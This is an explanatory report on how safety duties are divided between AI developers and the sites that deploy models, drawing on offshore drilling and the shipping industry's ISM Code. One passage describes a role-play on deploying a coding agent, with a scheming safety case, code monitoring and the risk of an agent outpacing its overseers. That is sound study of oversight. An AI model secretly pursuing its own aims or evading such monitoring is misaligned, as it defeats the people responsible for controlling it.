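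Reselling a model through a cloud provider splits the safety duties among more parties. On Bedrock, AWS carries out the human review that Anthropic requires for the Claude Fable models, and the customer is responsible for how its own product uses the output.

The law also limits how contracts can divide duties. The AI Act lets the parties allocate duties differently when a company puts its own name on a high-risk system. Its provisions on modified systems and changed purposes contain no such allowance, so a customer that repurposes a chat assistant for recruitment could not rely on a clause that leaves the provider's duties with the developer.

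### Assumptions of use and component safety cases

An *assumption of use* is a condition that must hold at the site for the developer's safety claims to be valid. Examples are that the test machines cannot reach the internet and that a pharmacist reads every answer about a dose. If such a condition fails, the developer's evidence no longer supports the claim that depends on it, even if the model is unchanged.

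Makers of safety-critical parts in older industries routinely state the conditions under which their products are safe. Barrett and colleagues cite the safety manuals that accompany parts for industrial control systems, and the assumptions that car-part makers state when they design a component without knowing which car will use it. Railway suppliers also list such conditions for their equipment. In each case, the buyer can compare the conditions with its own site and see what it has to provide.

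Their 2026 trial explored what happens to an AI buyer without such a document. For 12 weeks, a team of four played the staff of RobotCorp, a fictional robotics company whose chief executive wanted programmers to use an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. The company already had a satisfactory safety case for code written by humans, so the team focused on the new dangers, particularly *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. Google DeepMind had published a safety case on scheming in 2025, and the team tried to use it as part of RobotCorp's.

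The main obstacle was that DeepMind's case covered only Google's internal use of the model. It was nominally an inability argument, meaning that the model lacked the skills to cause severe harm by scheming, but it also assumed a certain quality of oversight. Barrett and colleagues concluded that it was really a control argument, which depends on people and systems catching the model if it misbehaves. RobotCorp would have received the model without DeepMind's oversight, so DeepMind's conclusion did not carry over.

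The two companies also had different ideas of an acceptable loss. DeepMind's case dealt with severe harm, which reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. A $500 million accident would have been fifty times RobotCorp's limit but too small for DeepMind's case to address. The case also had unresolved objections, some of which DeepMind's own researchers had identified.

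The team then tried to build its own case. It restricted the agent to product developers, added monitoring of the generated code, and planned ways to limit the damage if harmful code reached the robots. It withdrew a claim that its oversight would be equivalent, because it had no evidence for this and an AI agent works faster and produces more than a human programmer. It had still not resolved one serious objection at the end, that the agent might act faster than anyone could respond. The team never approved deployment, and changed the question to whether RobotCorp should invest in more controls and evidence.

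This was a role-play with an invented company and no real test data, so it can't show how often actual customers run into the same trouble. DeepMind was also not at fault for writing a case about its own premises. But the trial does show how much a customer would have to build for itself, and the pharmacy, unlike RobotCorp, has no safety engineers.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply a *component safety case* with each model. It would set out the assumptions of use, the duties these place on the customer, and how the model can fail, be attacked or scheme. It would also include test results for one identified version and set-up, so that the customer knows when the results are out of date. In RobotCorp's draft case, after a move to a new version of Gemini, the agent could not add code to the product again until the team had revalidated it.

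Developers may object that a detailed list of weaknesses would help attackers, though they could share the sensitive parts in confidence. A harder problem is that developers are losing the most convenient safety arguments. An inability argument that assumed nothing about oversight would work at any site, but Barrett and colleagues expect such arguments to fail for the most capable models. They also know of no safety case showing that training makes a model safe everywhere. Developers will therefore have to rely more on controls at the site, and the customer needs to know which controls those are.

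### The bridging document on the Deepwater Horizon

The oil industry uses a *bridging document* to divide safety duties at a shared site. The best-known example, written for the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico, was a bad one. An explosion on the rig on April 20, 2010 killed 11 people and injured 17. BP was in charge of the well, and its contractor Transocean ran the rig. Each company had its own safety management system. They agreed to use Transocean's on board and to write a bridging document to address the gaps between the two.

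Senior managers from both companies signed the five-page document. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), the document's central table listed six topics: fall protection, protective equipment, travel, general safe work practices, incident reporting and diving. All except incident reporting concerned injuries to individual workers. The document did not cover *process safety*, the prevention of major accidents such as blowouts.

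It left out the negative test, in which a crew lowers the pressure in a well to find out whether oil or gas leaks in. Transocean required a written, job-specific procedure for 106 key operations, including this test. The crew had run many negative tests since 2007, but the Board could find only one such procedure. BP's written plan of April 16 omitted the test. Transocean's manager on the rig told BP that it was "my policy" to do one before replacing the heavy drilling mud with seawater. The Board could not tell whether a different manager would have had the same policy.

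The crew ran a test on the day of the explosion and misread the result, so a fuller bridging document might not have saved the well. But if both companies had agreed on a procedure that clearly defined a pass, the crew would have had something to check their interpretation against.

BP managers had seen a better approach in May 2008, when a presentation proposed a responsibility matrix showing which safety barriers BP would manage and which the contractor would. The Board found no sign that anyone used it at the well. The drilling contract contained some process safety requirements, but they would not take effect until September 18, 2010, five months after the explosion. The bridging document provided for a joint steering team but set no date for forming it. Two months before the accident, a BP team had found that most bridging documents on its contractors' rigs were outdated or poorly understood.

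The Board concluded that the document had failed to meaningfully anticipate major accidents. It called for rules that make every party that creates the risk explicitly accountable for safety. Assigning duties before the accident would have been easier than dividing the blame afterwards. PBS's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Report Fingers BP's Safety Lapses* (2011) reported that federal investigators held BP mainly responsible but also faulted Transocean and Halliburton, another contractor. Transocean's own inquiry blamed decisions made mostly by BP, according to gCaptain's *Transocean Probe Blames Decisions*.

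Other companies have been as careless about this as BP and Transocean. In 2012 and 2013, regulators audited 11 rigs in the North Sea and found that bridging documents often left roles unclear. The people directly affected had not checked them well enough, and clients either did not audit their contractor's safety management system or looked mainly at equipment. A developer could make the same mistake by signing a contract that covers confidentiality and data protection at length but leaves out who confirms that a test network is sealed.

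### Who should have the final say

Even with a complete list of duties, the site operator may want to take an action that the developer considers unsafe. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) compares giving final authority to the developer of the most capable models with giving it to the organisation that deploys them.

The best argument for giving safety duties to the developer is that it sees danger first. It tests a model's abilities before anyone else can use it and understands the model's training and failures better than any customer. Some mistakes with very capable models may be irreversible, and a customer might not detect the problem in time to prevent one. A developer that hosts its model can also notice a pattern across thousands of customers when each of them sees only an isolated oddity.

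The deployer's best argument is that it knows what an action means, because it knows the local rules, the contracts and who has already approved what. Sending a file to an outside address may be routine at one bank and illegal at another, and the requests can look identical to the developer. Wang adds that the deployer bears the legal and commercial consequences, and describes the developer's position as "authority without consequence".

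Wang's point about consequences is weaker than the point about context. A deployer, like the pharmacy, may bear only part of the harm. An organisation that can leave others to bear the harm from its mistakes has a weak case for deciding alone, however well it knows its business. But a developer is also poorly placed to judge individual actions, especially on a closed government network where it can't see them.

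Wang divides the duties by layer, so that the developer decides what a model can do and whether it is safe to release, and the deployer decides whether a particular action goes ahead. Wang reads the EU's rules as a mixture that leans towards the provider, and the voluntary risk framework from NIST, the U.S. standards agency, as leaning strongly towards the deployer. Wang has an interest in the conclusion, because Wang works for Ond Holdings and recommends a method of approving AI actions from Wang's own earlier work, but the division is sensible for ordinary business use.

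Dividing safety duties between the developer and the site operator does not resolve the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War over a ban on mass surveillance. The ban covers a whole class of uses rather than a single action, and it has little to do with what the model can do. The department can argue that a private supplier should not overrule a government on lawful conduct, and Anthropic can argue that a supplier may choose what it sells. Better tests and better local knowledge would not settle that disagreement.

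The developer and the site operator can avoid much of the argument over safety procedures if either can stop the system but both must agree to restart it. A pause does little harm at a testing firm, where it delays some results. At a hospital, a needless stop could harm patients, so the hospital would need a way of working without the system before it gave a developer the power to stop it.

### A duty table for the pharmacy

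Suppose the pharmacy's assistant runs on the developer's servers under zero data retention, so the pharmacy has to keep the records itself. The six-month retention period for logs in the table comes from the AI Act, though the Act may not class this assistant as high-risk. The other deadlines are invented, and a real pharmacy and developer would have to negotiate their own.

Each procedure has one owner, because two owners can each leave it to the other. A real table would name the owner and a deputy beside the job title. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how the EU's code for general-purpose models separates ownership of a risk from oversight, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code assigns these roles within the developer's organisation, but a customer can divide its duties the same way. Here the head pharmacist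 owns the check on doses, and the quality manager tests whether it works.

| Procedure | Owner | Proof | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the assumptions of use for this model version | Developer's safety lead | Dated list, signed by both sides | Before the contract starts |
| Describe the model's known mistakes with doses | Developer's safety lead | Written summary with test results | Before launch; within 5 working days of finding a new type of mistake |
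| Read every answer about a dose before release | Head pharmacist | Reviewer's name, time and decision for each answer | Before the customer sees the answer |
| Slip wrong doses into the queue, with their release blocked | Pharmacy's quality manager | Number inserted and number caught | Every month |
| Block any dose above the set limit | Pharmacy's IT manager | Results of trying 20 excessive doses | Before launch and after every software change |
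| Keep prompts, answers and review decisions | Pharmacy's IT manager | Retrieval of a conversation that the quality manager picks at random | Keep for 6 months; retrieve within 2 working days |
| Give notice of a new model version | Developer's account manager | Dated notice with a list of changed assumptions | 30 days before the change |
| Retest the assistant on the new version | Pharmacy's quality manager | Results on a fixed set of 200 questions | Before the new version answers customers |
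| Switch the assistant off after a suspected harmful answer | Pharmacist on duty | Time of the alert and time of the stop; a drill every 3 months | Within 15 minutes |
| Tell the developer about the harmful answer | Head pharmacist | Report and the developer's acknowledgement | Within 24 hours |
| Restart the assistant | Head pharmacist | Written cause and correction, with the developer's agreement | Before the next customer uses it |

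## Building a safety management system that reaches distant sites

A duty table assigns each job, but the developer also has to find out when people at the site stop doing theirs and get a correction back to them. A safety management system is meant to do both. Shipping, where managers have difficulty reaching the ships, has run one for decades under the International Safety Management (ISM) Code. Bhattacharya (2012), in *The effectiveness of the ISM Code*, studied two tanker companies whose office staff visited each ship about once every three to six months.

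### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On March 6, 1987, the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, flooded and capsized. The British government's summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, puts the death toll at 193. Justice Barry Sheen, who led the inquiry, blamed the captain, the first officer and an assistant bosun. He also blamed the ferry company's management, which he said suffered from a "disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom, according to the Los Angeles Times' *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line’s ‘Sloppiness’*. The directors had not understood that they were responsible for running their ships safely.

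In 1988 Britain responded by requiring each passenger ship to carry a book of operating instructions and its owner to name someone ashore to oversee how the crew followed them. Both ideas became central to the ISM Code, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MSIS 2 International Management Code for the Safe Operation of Ships*, the British government's instructions to its auditors. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the Code in 1993. It became compulsory in July 1998 for some types of ship and in July 2002 for others.

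The Code was also a response to weak government inspection. From the late 1960s, shipowners moved their registrations to countries with lenient rules, such as Panama and Liberia, and by 2005 such countries held more than 80% of the world's registrations, according to Bhattacharya. The Code therefore requires each company to write its own safety system, and governments check that the system exists and works.

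### What the Code requires

IMO's *The International Safety Management (ISM) Code* first requires a company to have a policy stating how it will run its ships safely, assess the risks it has identified and protect against them. The Code describes commitment from the top as the cornerstone of good safety management, and British auditors interview senior managers to find out whether they are committed to the policy.

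The next element is *company responsibility*. One organisation is responsible for the ship, either the owner or a manager that has agreed to take over every duty under the Code. If a manager takes this on, the owner must report the manager's name to the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. The responsible company must write down who has authority over what and support a designated person ashore who monitors safety and has direct access to top management.

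The *master*, or captain, carries out the policy on board and reports weaknesses in the system to the office. The company must state clearly that the master has overriding authority on safety and pollution. In a crisis, the master can depart from the company's procedures without asking permission.

Shipboard procedures cover the key operations, often with checklists, and the crew must receive them in a language they understand. The company must also hold emergency drills, identify equipment whose sudden failure would be dangerous, and test its backups regularly. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency warns against too much paperwork, because an overcomplicated system overwhelms the people who use it.

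A *non-conformity* is a situation where evidence shows that the ship or company isn't meeting a requirement. The company needs procedures for reporting and investigating non-conformities, accidents and hazardous situations, and for preventing them from happening again.

The company must carry out an *internal audit* of its offices and ships at least every 12 months, or every 15 in exceptional circumstances. Its auditors should not work in the area they audit, unless the company is too small to avoid it. The company must also periodically check on outsiders who do safety work for it, such as recruitment agencies and maintenance contractors.

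Finally, the flag state, or an organisation acting for it, issues one certificate to the company and one to each ship, and a ship needs both to trade.

| | Document of Compliance | Safety Management Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The company, for named types of ship | One ship |
| What auditors examine | The office's management of safety | Whether the crew works by the company's system |
| Longest validity | 5 years | 5 years |
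| Checks in between | Every year, within 3 months of the anniversary | At least one, normally between the second and third anniversaries |
| Evidence Britain wants first | 3 months of running the system ashore and at sea | 3 months of running it on board, with an internal audit |
| Temporary version | Up to 12 months, for a new company or ship type | Up to 6 months, for a new ship, company or flag; extendable by 6 |

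If the flag state withdraws the company's document, every ship in the fleet loses its certificate too, so the office has a strong reason to care about its own audit. The audits are brief. A British auditor typically needs 6 to 12 hours for a cargo ship's first full audit, and tells the company at the outset that the audit covers only a sample and may miss problems.

### How one defect reaches the shore and comes back

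Suppose a ferry has a light on the bridge that shows whether the bow doors are shut. A deckhand sees that the light shows "shut" while a door is still open.

1. The deckhand tells the master, who posts someone at the doors to confirm by radio that they are shut before each departure.
2. The master records a non-conformity and sends it to the designated person ashore.
3. The company's engineers find that salt water has corroded a sensor, and that the maintenance plan never included checking it.
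4. The company replaces the sensor, adds a monthly test to the plan, and sends the new instruction to every ship with the same part.
5. The designated person tells the deckhand what happened to the report. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency considers feedback of this kind a powerful motivator.
6. At the next internal audit, someone opens a door and watches the light.

Most of the benefit comes in the fourth step, when a report from one ship protects the others. The sixth step matters because the new instruction could otherwise go unread.

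If a government auditor finds the fault first, the company must propose a correction that deals with the root cause, and it normally has up to three months to carry it out. A *major* non-conformity, one that seriously threatens people, the ship or the environment, keeps the ship in port until the company has done enough for the auditor to downgrade it. Another audit must follow within three months.

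For ordinary non-conformities, the auditor usually accepts written proof without returning to the ship. If the company misses the three-month limit, British practice is to close the note and open a new one. A fault could therefore be six months old while the records list one closed note and another still within its deadline. A developer that copies this scheme should track each fault under a single number from discovery to repair.

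### What accident and inspection records show

Far fewer ships are lost each year than before the Code. IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management* (2024), written by four outside experts, reports that the world lost about 200 ships a year three decades ago and 26 in 2023. But serious accidents such as fires, collisions and groundings rose 6%, from 2,773 in 2014 to 2,951 in 2023. Crew deaths and injuries from falls, enclosed spaces and lifeboats did not noticeably decrease over a similar period. None of these figures adjusts for the number of ships at sea.

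A study of Greek shipping that Bhattacharya summarises found that, among 268 accidents, the proportion due to human error fell from about 64% before the Code to 52% after it. For tankers and passenger ferries, it fell from about 84% to 55%. This is encouraging, since the Code is aimed at human error, but the proportion can also fall because other accidents increase. If human error causes 64 of 100 accidents and the other 36 rise to 59, its share drops to 52% even though it still causes 64 accidents. The study also left out other influences, including the oil companies' own inspections of tankers.

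Port inspections in the Asia-Pacific region give mixed results for a later period. IMO found that the number of inspections that turned up faults under the Code fell from 2,329 in 2013 to 1,190 in 2023, but inspectors detained a larger share of the ships with such faults, up from 24.8% to 37.6%. This may be because ships improved or because inspectors stopped recording minor faults.

The experts also read 65 accident reports and judged that weaknesses in the safety management system had contributed to 53 of the accidents. In 26 cases people had not followed written procedures, and in 11 there was no written procedure. The experts thought an inspection could have found the weakness beforehand in 50 cases, though for 13 of these they answered only "maybe" or "probably". They had selected nearly all the reports by searching for mentions of safety management, so safety management systems probably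 contribute to a smaller share of accidents in general. They also knew the outcome of each case, which makes warning signs easier to spot.

### What managers and seafarers told Bhattacharya

Between 2006 and 2009, Bhattacharya interviewed 20 office staff and 67 seafarers at the two tanker companies and spent 49 days on four voyages. Both companies held valid certificates, and port inspectors detained their ships less often than average.

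The managers said their systems were robust and that accidents happened when seafarers ignored the procedures. The seafarers said their own skill and experience kept them safe. The official procedures were the same across the fleet and didn't explain what to do when something went wrong. On one ship, the engineers relied on a manual they updated themselves, which included diagrams of that ship's machinery and pipes.

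Officers spent several hours a week on forms. They completed some long after the job and falsified others. The companies' auditors cross-checked the logbooks and checklists closely and questioned officers about inaccuracies, but they examined little besides paperwork. One auditor called checking documents "the only thing I do". Seafarers also kept quiet about mistakes, because most had short contracts and feared that they would not get another after a bad report. A chief officer told Bhattacharya that he and his colleagues reported only injuries and damage.

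Bhattacharya concluded that the Code had failed at these companies. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because the ships had good safety records and we don't know what those records would have been without the system. Two companies are also too few to represent an industry. But both were well-regarded, so their problems probably aren't limited to the worst operators. They also had almost everything a developer might ask a partner to show: certificates, audits, training and full sets of checklists.

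Other research supports the complaints about paperwork but is less negative overall. According to IMO, Vandeskog did fieldwork on eight ships over two and a half years and found that most seafarers held negative views of their safety management system. In Finland, Lappalainen and colleagues found that most of the maritime staff they consulted credited the Code with improving cooperation between ship and shore, though they also complained of bureaucracy. Surveys have been much more positive. In a 2004–2005 IMO survey, at least 96% of 3,109 respondents called the Code useful, but the experts in charge rejected the result because they thought supporters were more likely to have answered.

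### Evidence from other industries

Factories and chemical plants provide a better test, because researchers can compare companies with and without a certified system. Thomas (2012), in *A systematic review of the effectiveness of safety management systems*, searched seven databases for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau. Of 2,009 articles, 37 met the review's criteria, with 23 about everyday workplace injuries and 14 about rare catastrophic accidents. Only two dealt with shipping.

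The studies were of low quality. Eighteen of the 37 relied on what people said about safety at their own workplace. Many asked the same people to rate both the system and the site's safety, so a cheerful employee would rate both higher and create a link between the scores. Only one study was a randomised trial, and it did not measure accidents.

Two studies, in manufacturing and chemicals, found significantly lower accident rates at companies with certified safety management systems. The evidence on catastrophes was thinner, with four studies using objective measures in high-risk industries. In one, scores from a standard European audit predicted neither injuries nor leaks of dangerous substances. Another, from the United States, found no real link between everyday safety and catastrophic accidents. A third found fewer accidents on British offshore installations where managers were more committed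 to safety.

Thomas concluded that safety management systems appear to reduce accidents, and that effort across the whole system may matter more than any one part. The evidence that they reduce accidents is stronger for workplace injuries than for disasters. The American result suggests that a developer should not judge a testing firm by its small mishaps, because a firm with few of them may still be badly prepared for a model that gets out.

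Later work has not settled the question. IMO describes a 2016 study of 163 shipping companies in Greece, in which companies that also held a quality management certificate did better on measures of the Code's effectiveness. This may be because well-run companies are more likely to seek a second certificate. *The implementation of safety management systems in healthcare* (2025), a review of evidence from five countries, stresses that a system has to suit its setting. The ATSB has returned to the subject with its *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems*, after several investigations found significant problems with airlines' systems.

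### Why cause and effect are hard to establish

The International Transport Forum's *Safety Management Systems* blames a shortage of relevant statistics. More data would help, but several other difficulties would remain.

The Code eventually covered most of the world's large trading ships, so researchers have few similar ships without it for comparison. They could compare ships that had to comply by 1998 with those that had until 2002, but the two groups were different types of ship, with different cargoes and risks. Ships, navigation equipment and freight markets also changed during those years.

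Accident reports can be a misleading measure of safety. A company looks worse when a good system encourages people to report small accidents, and better when a bad one frightens them out of reporting.

Serious accidents are also rare. Suppose a ship has a 1% chance of one each year, and a good system halves it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, a researcher needs roughly

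*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

ship-years of records in each group, where *p*₁ is 0.01 and *p*₂ is 0.005. The answer is about 4,700, so two fleets of 100 ships would have to sail for 47 years.

AI testing produces repetitions much faster. Anthropic found incidents in about one of every 23,500 runs in its July search, and by the same formula, detecting a procedure that halved that rate would take about 1.1 million runs in each group. Large developers can do that many, but the formula assumes that the runs are independent, and all six of Anthropic's affected runs took place in one firm's environment. A million runs on one badly configured network are little evidence about other networks, so a fair trial would need many separate sites.

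### What carries over to AI

Under the Code, the responsible company is the one that runs the ship. At a partner site, the site operator has that role, and the developer is more like an oil company that charters a tanker. IMO reports that oil companies drew up their own standard, the Tanker Management and Self-Assessment, partly because they lacked confidence in certification under the Code. Developers can likewise set their own requirements and make access to a model depend on meeting them. This approach has limits too, since Bhattacharya saw officers backfilling forms on tankers that carried cargo for major oil companies.

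The ship's master's authority to stop work would also work well at AI sites. The engineer running a test should be able to halt it without asking a manager or the customer. The master's freedom to depart from procedures is more dangerous at an AI site, because an engineer in a hurry might use it to switch off a safeguard.

Annual audits and five-year certificates are far too slow for the technical side of a testing site, because an engineer can copy a test environment a thousand times, or open its network, in a few minutes. A job at Irregular may start and finish within three days. A mistake in a template is also repeated in every copy, whereas a broken sensor endangers only one ship.

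A developer could keep the Code's two levels and change what the second one covers. The first approval would go to the site operator, last a year, and cover staff, training and reporting. The second would cover an exact configuration of model version, tools, network routes and safeguards, and it would lapse if anyone changed that configuration. Software would compare each copy with the approved configuration before it started, and try to reach an outside address from it.

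| Change at the site | Nearest rule in the ISM Code | Possible rule for an AI site |
|---|---|---|
| 500 more copies of an approved environment | None | Automatic check of every copy; no new approval |
| A new tool inside the environment | None specific | New approval of the configuration |
| Internet access for a site approved as offline | New ship type: extra audit of the company | Review of the operator's approval as well as the configuration |
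| A more capable model in the same environment | None specific | New risk assessment before the first run |
| A different firm takes over the site | Temporary certificate, with an internal audit planned within 3 months | Temporary approval, with an audit before any test without safeguards |

The gaps in the middle column are a known weakness. IMO's experts recommended adding *management of change* to the Code, meaning a planned review of risks before a company changes how it works. AI sites need these reviews more than ships do. AISI's outdated judgement about internet access is an example of the fourth row.

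One advantage of faster change is that fixes can reach every site sooner. A shipping company may wait months for every crew to fit a new part, while a testing firm can correct its template and replace every copy the same afternoon. The human parts of the system, such as reporting problems, won't speed up as much. A testing firm that fears losing its largest customer has the same reason to stay quiet as a seafarer on a short contract.

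### Standards for AI management systems

The main international standard for AI management systems is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It requires an organisation to set a policy, assess risks, audit itself and correct faults, much as the ISM Code does. Its annex includes controls for dividing responsibilities among the organisation and its suppliers, partners and customers. It also includes controls for checking that what suppliers provide fits the organisation's approach to responsible AI. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the decision.

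A certificate under this standard covers an organisation's management system within a stated scope, like a shipping company's Document of Compliance. The standard has no equivalent of the certificate that each ship carries. A testing firm could hold a valid certificate under the standard while a particular network was open to the internet, and a developer that asked only for the certificate would not find out.

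The EU AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, with procedures for testing, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. It does not require deployers to run a matching system, so a hospital or employer may have nothing for the provider's system to connect to.

Two of the IMO experts' proposals for shipping would help close that gap. A company that delegates safety work would remain ultimately responsible for it, and whoever took it on would have to give the company access to all relevant systems and documents. IMO has not yet added either proposal to the Code, but a developer can include both in its next contract with a testing firm.

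## Appointing a designated person with the power to act

A report from a distant site does little good unless someone at head office reads it and has the authority to respond. Under the ISM Code, this is the job of the *designated person ashore*. AI developers have several roles that cover parts of this job. A shipping company can appoint a designated person and still fail to monitor its ships, as happened before the cargo ship El Faro sank in 2015.

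### What section 4 of the ISM Code requires

According to IMO, Section 4 requires a company to name one or more people ashore who act as a link with those on board and have "direct access to the highest level of management". The people ashore monitor safety and pollution prevention on each ship and make sure it gets the resources and support it needs from shore. Section 3 requires the company to give them the means to do this.

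The Code doesn't let the designated person stop a ship, and AMSA's *Designated persons*, guidance from Australia's maritime safety regulator, confirms that they do not overrule the master. AMSA also says people often mistake the post for just an emergency contact. Most problems should go through ordinary channels, but the designated person must be able to act when those channels have failed.

For domestic vessels, AMSA accepts a designated person who is available during hours that suit the operation. *The Evolving Role of the Designated Person Ashore*, a white paper from GMCG, a consultancy that trains people for the post, calls for someone available 24 hours a day, with contact details posted where the whole crew can see them. AMSA's rule is reasonable for a boat that ties up every evening, but a ship in mid-ocean needs the stricter standard, as does a testing firm that leaves a model running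 overnight.

*Designated Person Ashore* (Sollien, Jensen and Schøyen, 2014) reprints the International Maritime Organization's guidance on who can hold the post. A candidate needs one of three backgrounds: a college or university qualification in management, engineering or physical science; a ship officer's certificate and time at sea; or other formal education and at least three years in a senior ship-management job. Training must include taking part in at least one marine management system audit. The candidate should also have experience of winning lasting support from top management for safety improvements, and the company must keep documents proving the person is qualified.

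Someone can therefore qualify without having worked at sea. Sollien and colleagues consider a strong maritime background essential, because an auditor who doesn't know how a crew runs a ship won't know what to ask. They also found signs that companies often fail to meet even the official standard. It was not uncommon for surveyors from DNV GL, which audits ships' safety systems, to meet designated persons who hardly had the recommended qualifications. Judging those qualifications was not part of the surveyors' job, so a company could appoint an underqualified person and still pass the audit.

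### How four designated persons described the job

Sollien and colleagues interviewed four designated persons, all of them former captains. Two worked for the same tanker company, one for a ferry operator and one for a dry cargo carrier. They said they had direct access to top management, that their managers took safety concerns seriously, and that they could order safety equipment if they justified the cost. They relied more on trust than on formal authority. They could go over the heads of the technical department, but this was a drastic step, and they would first try to settle the matter with their colleagues.

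These accounts are encouraging, but they come from only four people, all describing their current employers. A designated person whose managers ignored every warning might not tell a researcher about it.

The Code does not define "top management". Sollien and colleagues found that the designated person at the ship manager V.Ships Norway reported to a safety and quality director but could go directly to the managing director. They point out that a managing director might suppress bad news to look good to the board, and that the Code does not require a way to bypass the managing director.

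They give the example of a fault serious enough to keep a ship in port. A designated person is unlikely to report one without consulting senior managers, who may prefer to call it a lesser fault and let the ship sail. In that situation, it would help if the designated person could telephone the chair of the board.

Some companies avoid the problem of access by appointing the chief executive as designated person. AFCAN's *The ISM designated person ashore* (2018), from a French association of ship's captains, calls this a stupid mistake and criticises the certifiers that accept it. The appointment leaves nobody whose job is to bring the chief executive unwelcome news. In a business with one boat, there may be no alternative, and AMSA allows the owner to be both master and designated person.

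### Keystone or scapegoat

Supporters describe the designated person as the keystone of the safety system, because everything that passes between ship and shore depends on the post. Others say the company has hired someone to blame. Anderson wrote in *Keystone or scapegoat?* that many grey areas remained in the role more than seven years after the Code first became compulsory. The worry about blame is understandable, because the Code produces audits and fault reports that investigators can read after an accident, and the designated person's name is on many of them.

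Evidence up to 2014 did not suggest that the danger was great. Sollien and colleagues looked at nine British accident investigations and found that none singled out the designated person. After the Full City ran aground in Norway and leaked about 300 tonnes of oil, a court sentenced the master and third officer to prison. The official report did not mention the designated person's role.

All four interviewees nevertheless thought they could become scapegoats if they were negligent. Three thought their own insurance might be useful in special circumstances, but none had any. Two firms that sold such policies recommended them, while the large marine insurers Gard and Skuld saw too little demand to offer one. An injured person would normally sue the shipowner, who has more money and is insured, but this protects the designated person less if the shipowner goes bankrupt.

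Prosecutors have charged designated persons too. Maritime Professional's *Breach of ISM Code* reports that the designated person of the Terry Siete pleaded guilty in Britain after people entered the ship's ballast tanks without a valid certificate that the air was safe. He was on board at the time. The owners were fined £5,000 plus costs.

New British regulations took effect on March 31, 2026, according to the UK Government's *MGN 708(M) Guidance on the merchant shipping international safety management regulations* (2026). The draft text of the UK Government's *The Merchant Shipping (International Safety Management (ISM) Code) Regulations 2026* (2026) requires the designated person to take the steps necessary to ensure that the ship complies with its safety management system. Failure to do so is a crime that carries up to two years in prison, the same maximum as for the master, while the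 company can only be fined. A designated person who took all reasonable steps has a defence.

Laverick's thesis on corporate manslaughter goes further, proposing that individuals as well as shipping companies should answer for deaths caused by failure to apply the Code, to deter complacency. This is fair when someone knew of a danger and could have removed it, as the man aboard the Terry Siete perhaps could. It is much less fair to a designated person who can neither give the master orders nor make the company spend money. The "all reasonable steps" defence also encourages such a person to put every warning in writing, which may protect them in court but makes the ship safer only if somebody acts on the warnings.

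### The sinking of El Faro

El Faro left Jacksonville, Florida, for Puerto Rico on September 29, 2015. On October 1 it sank near the Bahamas, close to the eye of Hurricane Joaquin, and all 33 people on board died. Its operator, TOTE Services, had a designated person who was himself a captain and so had the seafaring knowledge for the role. But *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017), the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's report, describes him as "overwhelmed with other duties".

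The company's designated person and one assistant, who was also the property manager, were the whole safety department for 25 vessels worldwide, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Steam Ship El Faro (O.N. 561732) Sinking and Loss of the Vessel* (2017). If both had worked 40 hours a week on nothing else, each vessel would have had about three hours of their time a week. A third post was vacant, and that August the company decided not to fill it. Managers who had been deck officers once helped captains plan around storms, but a reorganisation that began in 2013 replaced them with one manager who had never held a mariner's licence.

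Nobody ashore had the job of tracking the ship's position. The captain emailed his reports to several people, but a vice-president knew of no one with the specific duty of monitoring the reports. On September 30 the captain wrote that he had taken precautions for the hurricane, but nobody in the office asked what they were.

The same office had been more attentive a few weeks earlier. The designated person sent all ships a safety alert about Hurricane Danny, and when Tropical Storm Erika approached, managers asked El Faro's captain for his plans. He took another route and the ship completed the voyage safely. No procedure required these checks, so they happened only when somebody thought of them.

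The designated person is also supposed to make sure a ship has what it needs. El Faro's anemometer, which measures wind, had been broken for two or three months. The NTSB concluded that a working one would have helped the captain judge where his ship was relative to the storm. The shore engineer assigned to the ship knew about the fault but said nobody had told him to fix it. On the ship's voice recording, the captain said the company would not buy a new one.

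Insurance Journal (2016) reports that Philip Morrell, a TOTE executive, told investigators that the captain had "total responsibility" for safety, the route and when to sail. The ISM Code gives the master the final decision but also requires the company to support him. TOTE seems to have treated the captain's authority as a reason not to ask questions. In emails that year, one manager wrote of "dwindling confidence" in him and another called him the least engaged of four captains in the deck operation, but his personnel file recorded no such concerns.

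Two of the ship's officers were worried that night. The third mate called the captain at 11:05 p.m. and the second mate at 1:20 a.m., and both suggested changing course. The captain did not come to the bridge. The NTSB found that they had spoken in hints and preferences, as junior officers often do with a captain. The designated person is meant to be a link for everyone on board, but an officer who will only hint to the captain is unlikely to telephone head office about him in the middle of the night. If staff at the office had been following the ship, they could have called the captain.

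At about 7:00 a.m., the captain left a voicemail message for the designated person and then called the company's answering service, according to the transcript of the ship's recorder, which the NTSB released in 2016. He told the operator that the ship had water in a hold, a heavy list and no engine power. The operator kept taking down details such as the ship's name before connecting him to the designated person. The recording ends at 7:39.

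A quicker answer would probably not have saved anyone by then. The U.S. Coast Guard never managed to contact the ship directly, and the weather kept rescuers from seeing the area until October 3. The office would have had a much better chance of saving people if it had called the captain on the afternoon of September 30 to ask which forecast he was using and how he planned to avoid the storm.

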